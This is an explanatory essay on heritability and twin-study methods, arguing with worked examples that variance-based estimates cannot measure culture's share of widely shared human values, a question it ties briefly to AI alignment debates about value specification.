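# Why heritability estimates cannot measure culture's share of human values

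## What heritability is and why it comes up in debates about human values

In genetics, heritability is the fraction of a trait's variance, in a given population at a given time, that is associated with genetic differences between the population's members. Researchers estimate it in people mainly by comparing twins, and they have applied the method to attitudes and values as well as to height and disease. If a twin study puts the heritability of some attitude at 40%, that figure is a share of the variance in the attitude across the population studied. It does not mean that 40% of the attitude comes from genes and at most 60% from culture (what people acquire from one another by imitation, teaching and language).

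Some writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, care about culture's share of human values because it affects how much one would have to specify to reproduce those values. The specification would be short if values came from a few innate drives and long if they came from a large body of culture. *The heritability of human values*, by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, uses twin evidence against the view that people inherit some simple reward circuitry and learn the rest. Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that there are many values the genome cannot hardcode.

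### A fraction of the differences

In this literature, a trait is anything measurable about a person, such as height, blood pressure or a score on a questionnaire about immigration. Variance measures how much people in a group differ on a trait, and is calculated as the average squared distance from the group's mean. If five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7 with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the mean is 4, the squared distances are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and the variance is 2. If all five answered 6, the variance would be zero, however strongly they felt.

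Heritability describes a group, because it is a share of the variance within that group. In *Heritability: Five Battles*, Steven Byrnes imagines aliens who kill half the US population at random with a death ray. Every gene would work as before, but the heritability of lifespan in the US would drop sharply, because much of the variation in lifespan would have nothing to do with genes.

Calculating heritability requires a way to define what a person's DNA contributes to a trait. *So you think you can heritable?*, by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, does this with a thought experiment in which a million embryonic clones of one person are given to randomly chosen mothers around the world. The clones' average height after 25 years is the person's genotypic value for height. Heritability is the variance of genotypic values divided by the variance of actual values. Among adults worldwide, the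 variance of actual height is around 50 square centimetres, and the variance of genotypic height, which researchers have to estimate indirectly, is perhaps 40. The heritability of height is therefore about 40/50, or 0.8.

If height is 80% heritable, that doesn't mean a 170 cm adult got 136 cm from DNA and 34 cm from food. Before learning the definition of heritability, dynomight made this mistake, thinking that if charisma were 60% heritable, each person would get six of ten charisma points from genes and four from the environment. I suspect most people picture heritability in a similar way, which makes the 40/60 reading of attitudes feel natural.

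Geneticists use "heritability" in a broad and a narrow sense. Broad-sense heritability is all the genetic variance in a trait divided by the trait's total variance. Narrow-sense heritability includes only the additive part of the genetic variance, where each copy of a gene variant shifts the trait by a fixed amount whatever else is in the genome. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, a gene has a "tall" and a "short" variant. An organism with two short copies is 1 unit high, and one with two tall copies is 2 units high. One with a copy of each is also 2 units high, where simple addition would give 1.5. Narrow-sense heritability leaves out the variance from this effect, called dominance, and from interactions between different genes, called epistasis.

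### How twins give an estimate

Researchers cannot clone people and raise the copies in different families, so they study twins. Identical twins (monozygotic, or MZ) come from one fertilised egg and share practically all their DNA. Fraternal twins (dizygotic, or DZ) come from two eggs and, like ordinary siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds normally grow up in the same home. If genetic differences affect a trait, identical twins should resemble each other on it more than fraternal twins do.

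The researcher measures the trait in many pairs and computes one correlation for the identical pairs, rMZ, and another for the fraternal pairs, rDZ. A correlation of 1 means that the two twins always stand at the same distance from the average. A correlation of 0 means that they are no more alike than two strangers from the same population. The ACE model, the main tool of twin research since the late 1970s, then divides the variance into three parts that add up to 1:

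- A, the genetic component: the part that goes with additive genetic differences.
- C, the shared environment (the letter stands for "common"): whatever makes children of one family alike apart from their genes.
- E, the non-shared environment: whatever makes children of one family differ apart from their genes, including measurement error.

Identical twins have both their genes and their home in common, so rMZ = A + C. Fraternal twins have the home in common but only half the genetic part, so rDZ = A/2 + C. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves A/2, and the rest follows:

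A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

The last line means that differences between identical twins who grew up together cannot come from their genes or their home.

Suppose that on some attitude identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.3. Then A = 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4, C = 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, and E = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The attitude is 40% heritable, but the other 60% is not a measure of culture, because most of it is E. Byrnes, drawing on a list by the blogger Scott Alexander, includes in E the noise in questionnaires (people answer differently on different days), luck (one twin happens to make a friend who leads to a job and a spouse), random variation in biological development, and new mutations, which create about 360 genetic differences between the average pair of identical twins. Some of E may well be cultural, as when twins fall in with different crowds, but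 the twin correlations can't be used to work out how much.

C is not culture's share either, because it covers only what makes one family's children differ, as a group, from another's. A norm that every family in the country teaches adds nothing to it. The ACE equation in *Improving accuracy and precision of heritability estimation in twin studies* has a separate intercept for the population's overall level, and A, C and E are all departures from that level.

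The table compares the attitude with the Stanford Encyclopedia's worked example for height and with an invented trait on which fraternal twins are less than half as alike as identical twins.

| Case | rMZ | rDZ | A | C | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Height | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Invented trait | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.50 |

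A share of variance cannot be negative, so the negative value in the last row is a sign that the model does not fit. *Worldwide Well-Being*, a paper that uses simulated twins, treats a fraternal-twin correlation below half the identical-twin correlation as indicating non-additive genetic effects.

### Adoption

An adopted child gets genes from one set of parents and a home from another, so resemblance to the biological parents points to genes (or to the womb), and resemblance to the adoptive parents points to the home. Byrnes gives the example of alcoholism: for someone adopted as a young child, the biological parents' drinking predicts risk better than the adoptive parents' drinking does. Two unrelated children who grow up in the same adoptive home give the most direct estimate of C. They share a home but no more DNA than strangers, so under the model their correlation equals C. Identical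 twins who grow up in different adoptive families share genes but not a home. These comparisons are reliable only to the extent that agencies place children more or less at random. If an agency matches children to homes like the ones they came from, genes and home are correlated again.

### What the twin formulas assume

Byrnes says that calculating heritability from two correlations is extremely simple under certain assumptions and a mess without them, so the calculation alone is unlikely to settle the debate over nature and nurture.

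The most disputed assumption in twin studies is that of equal environments, meaning that the surroundings of identical twins are no more alike, in ways that affect the trait, than those of fraternal twins. Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, think this is false. Identical twins often share a placenta, which fraternal twins never do, and identical twins who shared one have more similar IQs and personalities than those who did not. People also respond in similar ways to children who look alike. Byrnes replies that part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding. If a child's genes make him headstrong, and headstrong children get stricter parents, the effects of that strictness count towards heritability by definition. The assumption fails only where parents treat twins alike because they know they are identical. Researchers have tested this in families where the parents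 were wrong about which kind of twins they had. Byrnes quotes the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, who takes such tests to show that the assumption is at least reasonable, though he would not trust the second decimal place of any estimate.

I would be a little less relaxed than that, because the formula doubles the gap between the two correlations and so doubles any error in it. If 0.05 of the identical twins' 0.5 correlation came from special treatment, correcting for it would lower the estimate of A from 0.4 to 0.3.

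The formulas also assume random mating. People tend to have children with people like themselves, and where that likeness is partly genetic, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation. This causes an error in the opposite direction, with some genetic influence counted as the effect of the home. If the true values are A = 0.4 and C = 0.1, but fraternal twins share 60% of the genetic part, they will correlate at 0.34, and the formulas will return A = 0.32 and C = 0.18.

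The formulas also assume that genetic effects are additive. Fraternal twins have roughly an even chance of matching on any one gene that varies, so, as Byrnes points out, they have only about a one in four chance of matching on two given genes. Where a trait depends on combinations of genes, they are therefore much less alike than identical twins, and the formulas overestimate A and underestimate C. Douglas Falconer, after whom the formulas are named, introduced the idea behind them informally and then rejected it as inadequate for this reason. Byrnes thinks that non-additive effects are important for personality and much of behaviour, which would make them a concern for attitudes too.

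Finally, the simple model has no separate term for genes that have different effects in different homes, so it includes these interactions in A. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that variance in traits always includes interactions of this general kind, so dividing it between genes and environment yields no useful number. Most philosophers of biology have agreed with him. Byrnes is inclined to think the problem is smaller, because of a 2020 adoption study of educational attainment in which the effects of biological and adoptive parents were additive.

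### What breeders wanted the number for

Until the early twentieth century "heritable" was just another word for "hereditary". Moore and Shenk trace the technical sense to J. L. Lush's *Animal Breeding Plans* of 1937. Breeders wanted to know how far a trait such as milk yield or seed production would respond if they bred only from the best animals or plants. Narrow-sense heritability, which geneticists write as h², answers that question:

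R = h² × S

S is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole herd, and R is how far the next generation's average moves. If the cows in a herd average 20 litres of milk a day, the breeder picks cows that average 24 and bulls from equally good lines, and h² is 0.4, then the daughters should average about 21.6. The limits of heritability do little harm here, because the breeder wants a forecast for one herd under conditions that will stay roughly the same, and doesn't need to explain how cows produce milk.

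Outside breeding, heritability helps predict a person's adult traits from their family history. dynomight also treats it as a measure of how much a trait could be changed by choosing among the genes or environments that are now common. If a trait is highly heritable, the ordinary differences between today's environments have little effect on it, so a parent should not expect to change it much by switching from one ordinary environment to another. Unusual or untried environments could still change it. Moore and Shenk think the measure has almost no value for human traits, while the philosopher Neven Sesardic defends it vigorously. They disagree about what heritability lets one infer about causes, not about its definition.

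### Heritable, inherited, innate, fixed

Lala and Feldman (2024) describe two common errors in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*. One is treating heritability as a property of a trait, when it is a property of a sample. The other is inferring what causes a trait from what causes its variation. Most of the confusion about values comes from the second error, and a few words that are easily mistaken for synonyms add to it.

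A trait can be inherited without being heritable. People inherit religions and fortunes from their parents, and nearly everyone gets a native language that way, yet the heritability of native language is about zero. A Turkish baby raised in a Korean household grows up speaking Korean. Genes can also build a trait without accounting for much of its variation. They build the human hand, but as *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* points out, much of the variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents with power tools and machines.

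A trait can be heritable without being innate. Divorce could not exist without marriage, but it is heritable because genes affect personality and looks, which affect how marriages go. The sociologist Christopher Jencks gives the case of a society that despises red-haired children, starves them and bullies them at school. Genes for red hair would then go with low IQ scores, and a geneticist who knew nothing of the society's customs would mistake them for genes for intelligence. dynomight guesses that speaking English is perhaps 30% heritable worldwide, because many people learn it as a second language during a long education, and how long people stay in education is partly heritable. Similarly, an attitude to a political party can be heritable even if the party is younger than its voters.

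A heritable trait can still change with the environment. Researchers have estimated the heritability of height at close to 90% in many populations. Yet South Koreans are on average almost five inches taller than North Koreans, whose gene pool is much the same, because North Koreans have had less to eat. Both findings can be true because heritability concerns how far people are from their own population's average, and differences in food changed the average itself.

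## Why a value that everyone shares adds no variance

The average level of a value does not affect its heritability, just as the five-inch difference in average height between South and North Koreans does not affect the heritability of height in either country. A few lines of algebra show why.

### How the mean drops out

Take an attitude that people can score on a scale, such as how wrong it is to keep a wallet found in the street. One person's score is

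score = m + a + c + e

Here m is the population mean, and a, c and e are the points that a person's genes, their home and everything else, respectively, add to or subtract from that mean. These are amounts for one person, whereas the capitals A, C and E in the twin model are shares of the variance across everybody.

Putting this score into the formula for the variance gives

variance = average of (score − m)² = average of (a + c + e)²

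The m has cancelled. The simple twin model also assumes that the three departures are uncorrelated with one another, in which case

variance = variance of a + variance of c + variance of e

and dividing each term by the total gives A, C and E. Nor can the twin correlations bring the mean back. A correlation is the average product of the two twins' distances from the mean, divided by the variance, so m has already gone before anyone applies the formulas.

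Suppose that what people learn from others adds k points to each person's score. Each person's k is the population's average k plus that person's difference from it. The average is the same for everybody, so it belongs to m, and only the differences can enter a, c or e. If everyone in a society learns the norm equally well, the differences are all zero, and the norm contributes nothing to a, c or e, whether it adds a tenth of a point to everyone's score or forty points.

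The five people's answers of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 had a variance of 2. If a school campaign raises each answer by one, the answers become 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The mean rises from 4 to 5, but each answer is as far from the mean as before, so the variance is still 2.

The equation also shows why heritability is not a share of one person's score. Ned Block's *How heritability misleads about race* (1995) quotes Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, telling CNN that 60% heritability meant 60% of the IQ in any given person. But someone with an IQ of 110, in a population that averages 100, gets 100 of those points from m, the population mean, which heritability leaves out. The other 10 might be 15 from genes and minus 5 from the rest, or minus 5 from genes and 15 from the rest.

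### When nobody differs

If everyone in a society gives the same answer, the genetic variance and the total variance are both zero, so the heritability of the answer is 0/0, which is undefined. A heritability of zero means that people's answers differ and that none of these differences go with genetic ones. Block illustrates the difference between zero and undefined heritability in a footnote about two fields of genetically identical corn, one in Iowa and one in the Mojave Desert. Within each field, the plants vary in height for environmental reasons alone, so the heritability is zero. If all the corn in the Mojave dies, no variation is left there and the heritability is undefined.

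A trait whose heritability is undefined can still have genetic or cultural causes. Everyone might give the same answer because humans evolved to give it, or because every school and family in the country teaches it.

Real questionnaires seldom produce exactly zero variance, because somebody always misreads the question. Suppose that 9,999 people in 10,000 say it is wrong to torture a child for fun. If the one exception ticked the wrong box, the heritability of the answer will be about zero. If a rare genetic condition blunts that person's feelings for others, it could be high. Neither figure would help explain why the other 9,999 agree. Twin researchers have little reason to ask such a question, since they cannot compute a correlation without differences. Their results therefore come from a selective sample of what people value, the attitudes on which people disagree.

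### One society, then two

In a hypothetical lenient society, the wallet attitude has a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, so its variance is 10² = 100. Twin researchers there find A = 0.4, C = 0.1 and E = 0.5, so 40 points of the variance are genetic, 10 come from differences between homes, and 50 are the remainder. Identical twins share 40 + 10 = 50 of the 100 points, so they correlate at 0.5. Fraternal twins share half the genetic part and all of the home part, which is 20 + 10 = 30 points, so they correlate at 0.3.

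A strict society has the same genetic make-up, the same spread of homes, and the same amount of luck and measurement error as a lenient one. The only difference is that its culture teaches every child a sterner rule about other people's property, which raises every score by 20 points, or 2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the strict society scores higher than about 98% of people in the lenient one. Yet a twin study in the strict society would find the same correlations, and so the same estimates of 0.4 for genes, 0.1 for homes, and 0.5 for luck and error, because adding 20 points to every score raises the mean without changing the variance.

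If one study includes equal numbers of people from both societies, the pooled mean is 60, with the lenient society's mean 10 points below it and the strict society's 10 points above. That gap adds 10² = 100 to the variance, which doubles to 200. Twins in a pair always come from the same society, so they share all of the added 100. Identical twins now correlate at (50 + 100)/200 = 0.75 and fraternal twins at (30 + 100)/200 = 0.65. The usual formulas give A = 2 × (0.75 − 0.65) = 0.20 and C = 2 × 0.65 − 0.75 = 0.55.

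| Twins from | Mean | Variance | rMZ | rDZ | A | C | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient society | 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Strict society | 70 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 60 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Heritability has halved and the shared environment has risen from 10% to 55%, though nobody's genes, home or opinions have changed. Genetic differences still account for 40 points of variance, but the total is now 200 points.

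The estimates also depend on the mix of the sample. If only one twin pair in ten came from the strict society, the between-society gap would add 36 points instead of 100, and the same formulas would give a heritability of 29% and a shared environment of 34%. Asking which of these figures is the real heritability of the attitude makes no sense. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, compares the question to asking for the variance of income without naming a country and a year.

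Pooling the two societies captures only the part of culture on which they differ. If both teach children that promises are binding, that lesson affects the mean of the pooled sample but not its variance, just as it did within each society. Even a sample of every society on Earth would contain no variance from norms that all of them teach.

The 55% doesn't isolate culture's effect either. In the example, culture caused the gap, but a researcher with only the twin data couldn't know that. If the strict society scored higher because it was richer, or because a harsh climate made lost property matter more, the correlations would be the same. Real countries differ in all these respects at once, so attributing a gap between them to culture requires other kinds of evidence.

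Even a genetic difference between the societies would be counted in C. Suppose gene variants that raise the score were more common in the strict society. Fraternal twins there would both have parents from that society, so they would share all of its average genetic advantage instead of half, and the formulas would count that advantage as shared environment. This is an extreme case of people having children with people like themselves. Block cites Lewontin's estimates, based on identified genes such as those for blood types, that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within ethnic groups, 8% between ethnic groups of the same race, and 7% between the major races. Large genetic differences between societies are therefore a poor default guess, though an average over many genes cannot settle the matter for any particular trait. Skin colour is a well-known exception, and Lala and Feldman point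 out that its genes are not representative of the rest of the genome.

### Lewontin's seeds

Lewontin made the classic argument about group averages in 1970, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The year before, the psychologist Arthur Jensen had used the high heritability of IQ among white Americans to argue for a genetic gap in IQ between white and black Americans. Shen and Feldman place Lewontin's argument in his long campaign against biological determinism.

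In Block's retelling, a handful of seed from a bag of ordinary, genetically varied corn grows under uniform light in a uniform nutrient solution. The plants differ in height, and because their environment is the same, the heritability of height is 100%. A second handful from the same bag grows under equally uniform conditions, but in a poor solution. These plants also differ in height, again with a heritability of 100%, but all of them are stunted. The difference between the two groups is entirely environmental. Block adds that the stunted plants might even have had the genes for greater height, with the poor solution more than cancelling their advantage.

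The argument holds however high the heritability is. In a letter in The Harvard Crimson's *The Mail*, Lewontin wrote that he had been willing to grant that IQ was 100% heritable among white Americans, since it made no difference to the question of race.

A botanist who had only the stunted plants would measure a heritability of 100%, even though the poor solution had affected every plant. The same would be true of the healthy plants, which would not have grown at all without the good solution. Likewise, a heritability estimate made within one society does not include the effect of a norm that reaches everyone in it. If the botanist pooled both groups of plants and their averages differed by 2 within-group standard deviations, heritability would drop from 100% to 50%.

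Jensen accepted that heritability within groups could not prove a genetic difference between them, but he replied that the higher the heritability in both groups, the more likely it was that they also differed genetically. Block allows that this might be a fair guess for someone who knew nothing else about the groups, but he shows how easily such guesses fail. Women are shorter than men, and height varies for both genetic and environmental reasons in both sexes, but it would be wrong to conclude that women must be underfed.

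For IQ, people also know that the average score of Dutch 18-year-olds rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982. With a standard deviation of 15, that is a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, far too quick for genetic change to explain. So the invented gap between the lenient and strict societies is large but not absurd. Anyone applying Jensen's principle to values would have the same difficulty, since societies are known to teach their children different things.

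### Genes that everyone shares

Like shared culture, genes that everyone carries and that affect everyone alike go into m and add no variance. Block imagines a million clones of the politician Newt Gingrich, raised in very different environments. They would differ somewhat in IQ, and the heritability of IQ among them would be zero, even though each of them needed many genes to grow a brain. The corn in a single pot is the opposite case, where identical surroundings push heritability to 100%. Neither figure measures how much the identical factor contributed.

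Byrnes asks what would happen if everyone had the same DNA. People would vary much less in eye colour and somewhat less in height. They would vary almost as much as they do now in the number of arms, because most people with fewer than two presumably lost one by accident. So the number of arms has a low heritability, although genes build arms. Block gives the similar example of fingers, whose number varies because of accidents and problems in the womb, such as those caused when pregnant women took thalidomide.

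In a country where everyone grows up speaking the same language, native language has no variance and its heritability is undefined, even though children there learn their language from other people just as thoroughly as children elsewhere. In a sample pooled from the whole world, native language varies a great deal. Twins who grow up together nearly always have the same native language, whether they are identical or fraternal, so both correlations are about 1. The formulas then give a heritability of zero (A = 0) and C = 1.

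| Trait | Where it comes from | Heritability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of arms | Genes build them in everyone | Low |
| Native language, worldwide | Children learn it from others | Zero |
| Native language, in a one-language country | Children learn it from others | Undefined |

Block distinguishes heritability from genetic determination. A trait is genetically determined if genes code for it and it is bound to develop in any normal environment. This is a looser, yes-or-no concept rather than a number, and it depends on what counts as normal. It also applies to some mental traits. For example, a newborn who sucks a pacifier with an unusual shape, such as a cube, will look longer at a picture of that shape. Genes very probably code for something that coordinates touch and sight, yet there may be little or no genetic variation in that trait.

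One could try to rescue heritability by widening the population, a possibility that the philosopher Elliott Sober has raised and Block discusses. The number of digits is hardly heritable among humans, but it is highly heritable in a population that also includes animals with other numbers of digits. Pooling the lenient and strict societies is the same move, and Block's objection applies to both. There may be no species that differs in the required way, and if merely possible species count, then everything is heritable relative to some range of them. Likewise, every existing society may share a given norm, and twin studies cannot sample an imagined society that lacks it.

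### Why complex adaptations should be universal

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that evolution should make the genes for complex mental mechanisms the same in nearly everyone. They start from the fact that the parts of a complex mechanism depend on one another. A car engine stops working if someone substantially redesigns almost any one component without redesigning the others. Eyes and immune systems also have interdependent parts, and Tooby and Cosmides think the mechanisms behind seeing, cooperating and handling threats do too.

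Building such a mechanism takes many genes, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a mechanism needed 20 particular gene variants and each person had a 90% chance of carrying each one, only about 12% of people would have the full set. If the chance were 50% for each, only about one person in a million would. A complex mechanism can develop reliably only if almost everyone has the genes for it.

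Natural selection uses up the variation it acts on. A variant that helps its carriers becomes more common until everyone has it, and at that point, in Tooby and Cosmides's terms, the trait has zero heritability. But they write that no sensible person would say the trait had then lost its genetic basis. Their example is the number of legs, and they also list language capacity, haemoglobin and the prefrontal cortex. They therefore advise anyone who studies complex adaptations to look for features that are inherited but not heritable. Some critics had held that evolutionary claims about a trait are invalid unless the trait is heritable. Tooby and Cosmides reply that this confuses heritable variation, the raw material of selection, with uniform design, its product.

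They must then explain why people vary genetically as much as they do, and part of their answer is disease. Parasites breed far faster than their hosts and adapt to the proteins they commonly meet, so unusual proteins help protect a host. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the other two, but the layout is the same for the people inside. As a side effect, this variation can alter how a shared mechanism is set. They suppose that all humans have the same mechanism for regulating aggression, and that some people have a shorter fuse because their proteins differ. Twin researchers would find that the length of the fuse is heritable, but would learn nothing about the mechanism from that figure.

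They allow an exception for traits that are more advantageous when they are rarer. Predators learn to look for the most common colour of prey, so prey of rare colours survive more often, and selection maintains several colours indefinitely. Fighting and retreating might both persist in the same way. But they doubt that whole sets of genes could code for alternative strategies in people, because sexual reproduction would reshuffle the genes and break up the sets.

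Their case is mainly theoretical. It is strongest for organs, where anyone can check that people have two lungs and a pancreas, and it applies to the mind only so far as the mind consists of intricate evolved mechanisms, which is disputed. Still, it gives a good reason to expect a large genetic contribution that twin studies cannot measure. The cancelling of the mean favors neither culture nor evolution as the source of most shared values, because a value held by every human being would add no variance whether it evolved or every society taught it.

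A shared value could also come from genes and culture together. Tooby and Cosmides argue that we can't split what develops in a person into a genetic part and an environmental part, because learning requires mechanisms that can learn. In one theory, girls learn typically female behaviour by watching their parents, but then something must already lead them to copy their mothers more than their fathers. So the mean is not a sum of genetic points and cultural points that a better statistic could separate. We can still ask how many bits it would take to specify the genes and how many to specify the culture, but a ratio of variances doesn't measure that either.

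### Subcultures do show up

This applies only to values that everyone in a society shares. Religions, regions and social classes within one society teach different things, and those differences do create variance. Which component of the variance they add to depends on how people come to belong to a group.

If the lenient and strict societies were instead two religious communities of equal size in one country, with the same 20-point gap between their teachings, culture would cause 100 of the 200 points of variance. If people stayed in the community they were born into, both twins in a pair would always belong to the same one, and C would be 55%, as in the earlier pooled result.

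Suppose instead that people choose their community as adults, and that a partly genetic temperament determines which one they choose, so that identical twins always choose alike and fraternal twins are half as alike in their choices. The temperament has no other effect on the attitude. Identical twins will correlate at 0.75 as before, but fraternal twins only at 0.40, and the formulas will give a heritability of 70%. If each twin instead joins a community by chance, independently of the other, the effect of the teaching goes into E.

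| How people come to belong | rMZ | rDZ | A | C | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Heritable temperament | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chance, for each twin separately | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Culture is responsible for half the variance in every row. The 70% in the middle row is correct, because genetic differences affect which community people choose, and the community affects their attitudes. But it doesn't show that the communities' teaching hardly matters. The table deliberately keeps the cases separate, while real membership mixes them. A person may grow up in a church, stay partly because of temperament, and leave because of a chance friendship.

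There is evidence that genes affect which surroundings people end up in. Block cites studies that found some heritability in how warmly parents treat a child, how many hours of television the child watches, and how many toys the child has. This is probably because genes influence how children behave, which in turn affects their surroundings, as when parents become stricter with a headstrong child.

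Even a norm that everyone accepts can create differences if it prescribes different things for different people. In Block's example, when only women wore earrings, everyone shared the rule, yet wearing an earring was highly heritable because the rule followed the difference between XX and XY chromosomes. Once men began to wear earrings too, the heritability presumably fell. So the claim that a shared value adds no variance holds strictly for values that move everyone by the same amount.

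Subcultures cause a further problem for studies that use DNA instead of twins. Ethnic and cultural subgroups often differ slightly in how common certain gene variants are, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can produce false associations between variants and traits. Its example is a sample of people of European descent that includes both Parisians and English immigrants to the United States. If the two groups had learned different attitudes to, say, state pensions, any variant that was more common among Parisians would correlate with the Parisian attitude, even if it had no effect on anyone's opinions. In a twin study, the same cultural gap would count as shared environment, because both members of a pair come from the same group.

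## How culture changes heritability estimates

In the wallet example, the strict society's rule raised every score by the same 20 points, so the heritability stayed at 40%. Real norms often also change how much people differ. A school campaign about lost property might mainly affect children whose parents had never mentioned the subject, bringing their scores closer to everyone else's. The heritability of the attitude would then rise without any genetic change.

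### When a norm spreads

Suppose that the variance of an attitude is 1, of which 0.4 is genetic and 0.6 environmental, so its heritability is 40%. A norm then spreads through the schools until most children learn much the same thing. The environmental variance drops to 0.2 while the genetic variance stays at 0.4, which raises the heritability to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. Culture now has more influence on the attitude than before, because children who would once have picked up their family's view learn the norm instead. Anyone who took heritability for the genes' share of the attitude would wrongly conclude that culture's influence had shrunk.

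In *Cultural evolution of genetic heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021) model the effects of this continuing cultural change. They split environmental variance into an ecological part, such as differences in sunlight, and a cultural part, such as differences in sunscreen use. They assume that cultural conditions are spread evenly between a worst and a best state, so the cultural variance is the square of the distance between them, divided by 12. Narrowing that distance by 42% therefore cuts the variance to about a third. They expect such narrowing to be common because people copy the majority and the successful, and punish those who break norms.

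New practices, by contrast, lower heritability at first. For example, a practice might move each adopter's score by 1 point (one standard deviation at the start), and people might adopt it regardless of their genes. When a tenth of the population has adopted it, it adds 0.09 to the variance, and the heritability falls from 40% to 37%. When half have adopted it, it adds 0.25, and the heritability is 32%. Once everyone has adopted it, the population's average has moved by the full point, but the added variance is zero and the heritability is 40% again.

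The genetic variance has stayed at 0.4 so far, but culture can change it too. Pale skin raises the risk of skin cancer under strong sun, and sunscreen, hats and shade reduce the difference in risk between pale-skinned and dark-skinned people. Uchiyama and colleagues call this masking, and they expect it to lower the heritability of skin cancer. Tanning salons would unmask the same genetic difference and raise the heritability. Uchiyama and colleagues knew of no study that had tested these predictions.

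| Situation | Genetic variance | Environmental variance | Heritability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the norm | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% |
| The norm evens out upbringing | 0.40 | 0.20 | 67% |
| The norm also masks most genetic differences | 0.10 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Half the population has adopted a new practice | 0.40 | 0.85 | 32% |

The norm in the third row influences people most strongly, yet heritability there is lower than before any norm existed. A rise or fall in heritability is therefore a poor guide to whether culture has become more or less influential. The abstract of the 2020 preprint by Uchiyama and colleagues made the simpler claim that behavioural genetics systematically inflates heritability. The published abstract drops that claim and describes culture as masking, unmasking or even reversing genetic effects.

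### Reading lessons and birth rates

Uchiyama and colleagues take their clearest case from a 2008 study by Samuelsson and colleagues, who tested reading and spelling in young twins. In Australia, the heritability of the scores was 0.84 in kindergarten and 0.80 in first grade. In Sweden and Norway, it rose from 0.33 to 0.79 between the same grades.

Australian kindergartens teach children to read, while Scandinavian kindergartens concentrate on social, emotional and aesthetic development and leave reading lessons until a year later. Until then, a Scandinavian child's reading depends heavily on how much the parents teach at home, which varies a lot between families. School then gives all the children similar lessons, and the differences that remain are mostly genetic. As heritability rose in Scandinavia, the share of variation due to the shared environment fell by almost the same amount, as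 we would expect if this explanation is right.

This is good evidence because the Scandinavian figure rose within a year, when teaching became uniform. But it concerns a skill in which genes and teaching work together, and it doesn't show whether a uniform moral education has the same effect on values.

In the United States, the heritability of how many children people have rose considerably in the middle of the twentieth century. Uchiyama and colleagues think new social values probably caused the rise. Once it was acceptable to have few children, many or none, genetic differences in preferences could affect family size more. By the same reasoning, rigid norms about childbearing, or a one-child policy, should lower the heritability.

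So heritability rose among the Scandinavian children because their surroundings became more uniform, and among American parents because the acceptable choices became more varied. Both explanations are plausible, but because the theory can explain a rise either way, its proponents need to say in advance whether a given norm will mask genetic differences. Uchiyama and colleagues do make some testable predictions. One concerns the heritability of political orientation, which rises among American twins in their early twenties, around the time they leave home, as fraternal twins become less alike and identical twins do not. The rise should come later in Italy and Croatia, where people leave home after 30 on average.

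### Which societies the twins come from

A heritability estimate depends on the range of environments in the sample, and twin studies have sampled a narrow range. Uchiyama and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis, meant to cover essentially all twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, in which 94% of the twin pairs came from Western populations. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia supplied almost 60%, and the Nordic countries another 25%. China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supplied 4%, and the rest of the world, where most people live, supplied 2%.

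The countries that dominate the sample have similar schooling, health care and wealth, and similar cultures. For example, they score high on individualism and on prosociality towards strangers. Combining a Danish twin study with a British one therefore adds little cultural variance, and values common to the West have almost no effect on the combined estimate.

The same samples can also hide divisions within a country. In a meta-analysis of American studies, the heritability of IQ was 0.61 for families two standard deviations above average in socioeconomic status and 0.26 for families two below. In western Europe and Australia, it hardly varied with status. Uchiyama and colleagues suggest that the environments of poorer American families differ more because these families are split into more separate cultural groups, with schools of very unequal quality.

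A rival explanation for higher heritability in richer families is that these families can better match a child's surroundings to the child's abilities, which amplifies small genetic differences. This implies low heritability in poor countries, whereas Uchiyama and colleagues expect it to be high there wherever schools and homes are uniformly poor. The existing data do not settle the matter. Some researchers find that shared-environment variance is larger in poorer families, as the cultural account implies, while others find that genetic variance is smaller.

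A pattern found within countries can reverse between them. In the United States and France, people in the north have less vitamin D than people in the south because they get less sun. But across Europe, people in northern countries have more than people in southern ones. Differences in skin colour may explain part of this, though researchers also point to northern diets. Volunteers who ate a traditional Norwegian fish dish three times in two days got 54 times the recommended daily dose.

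### Objections to the theory

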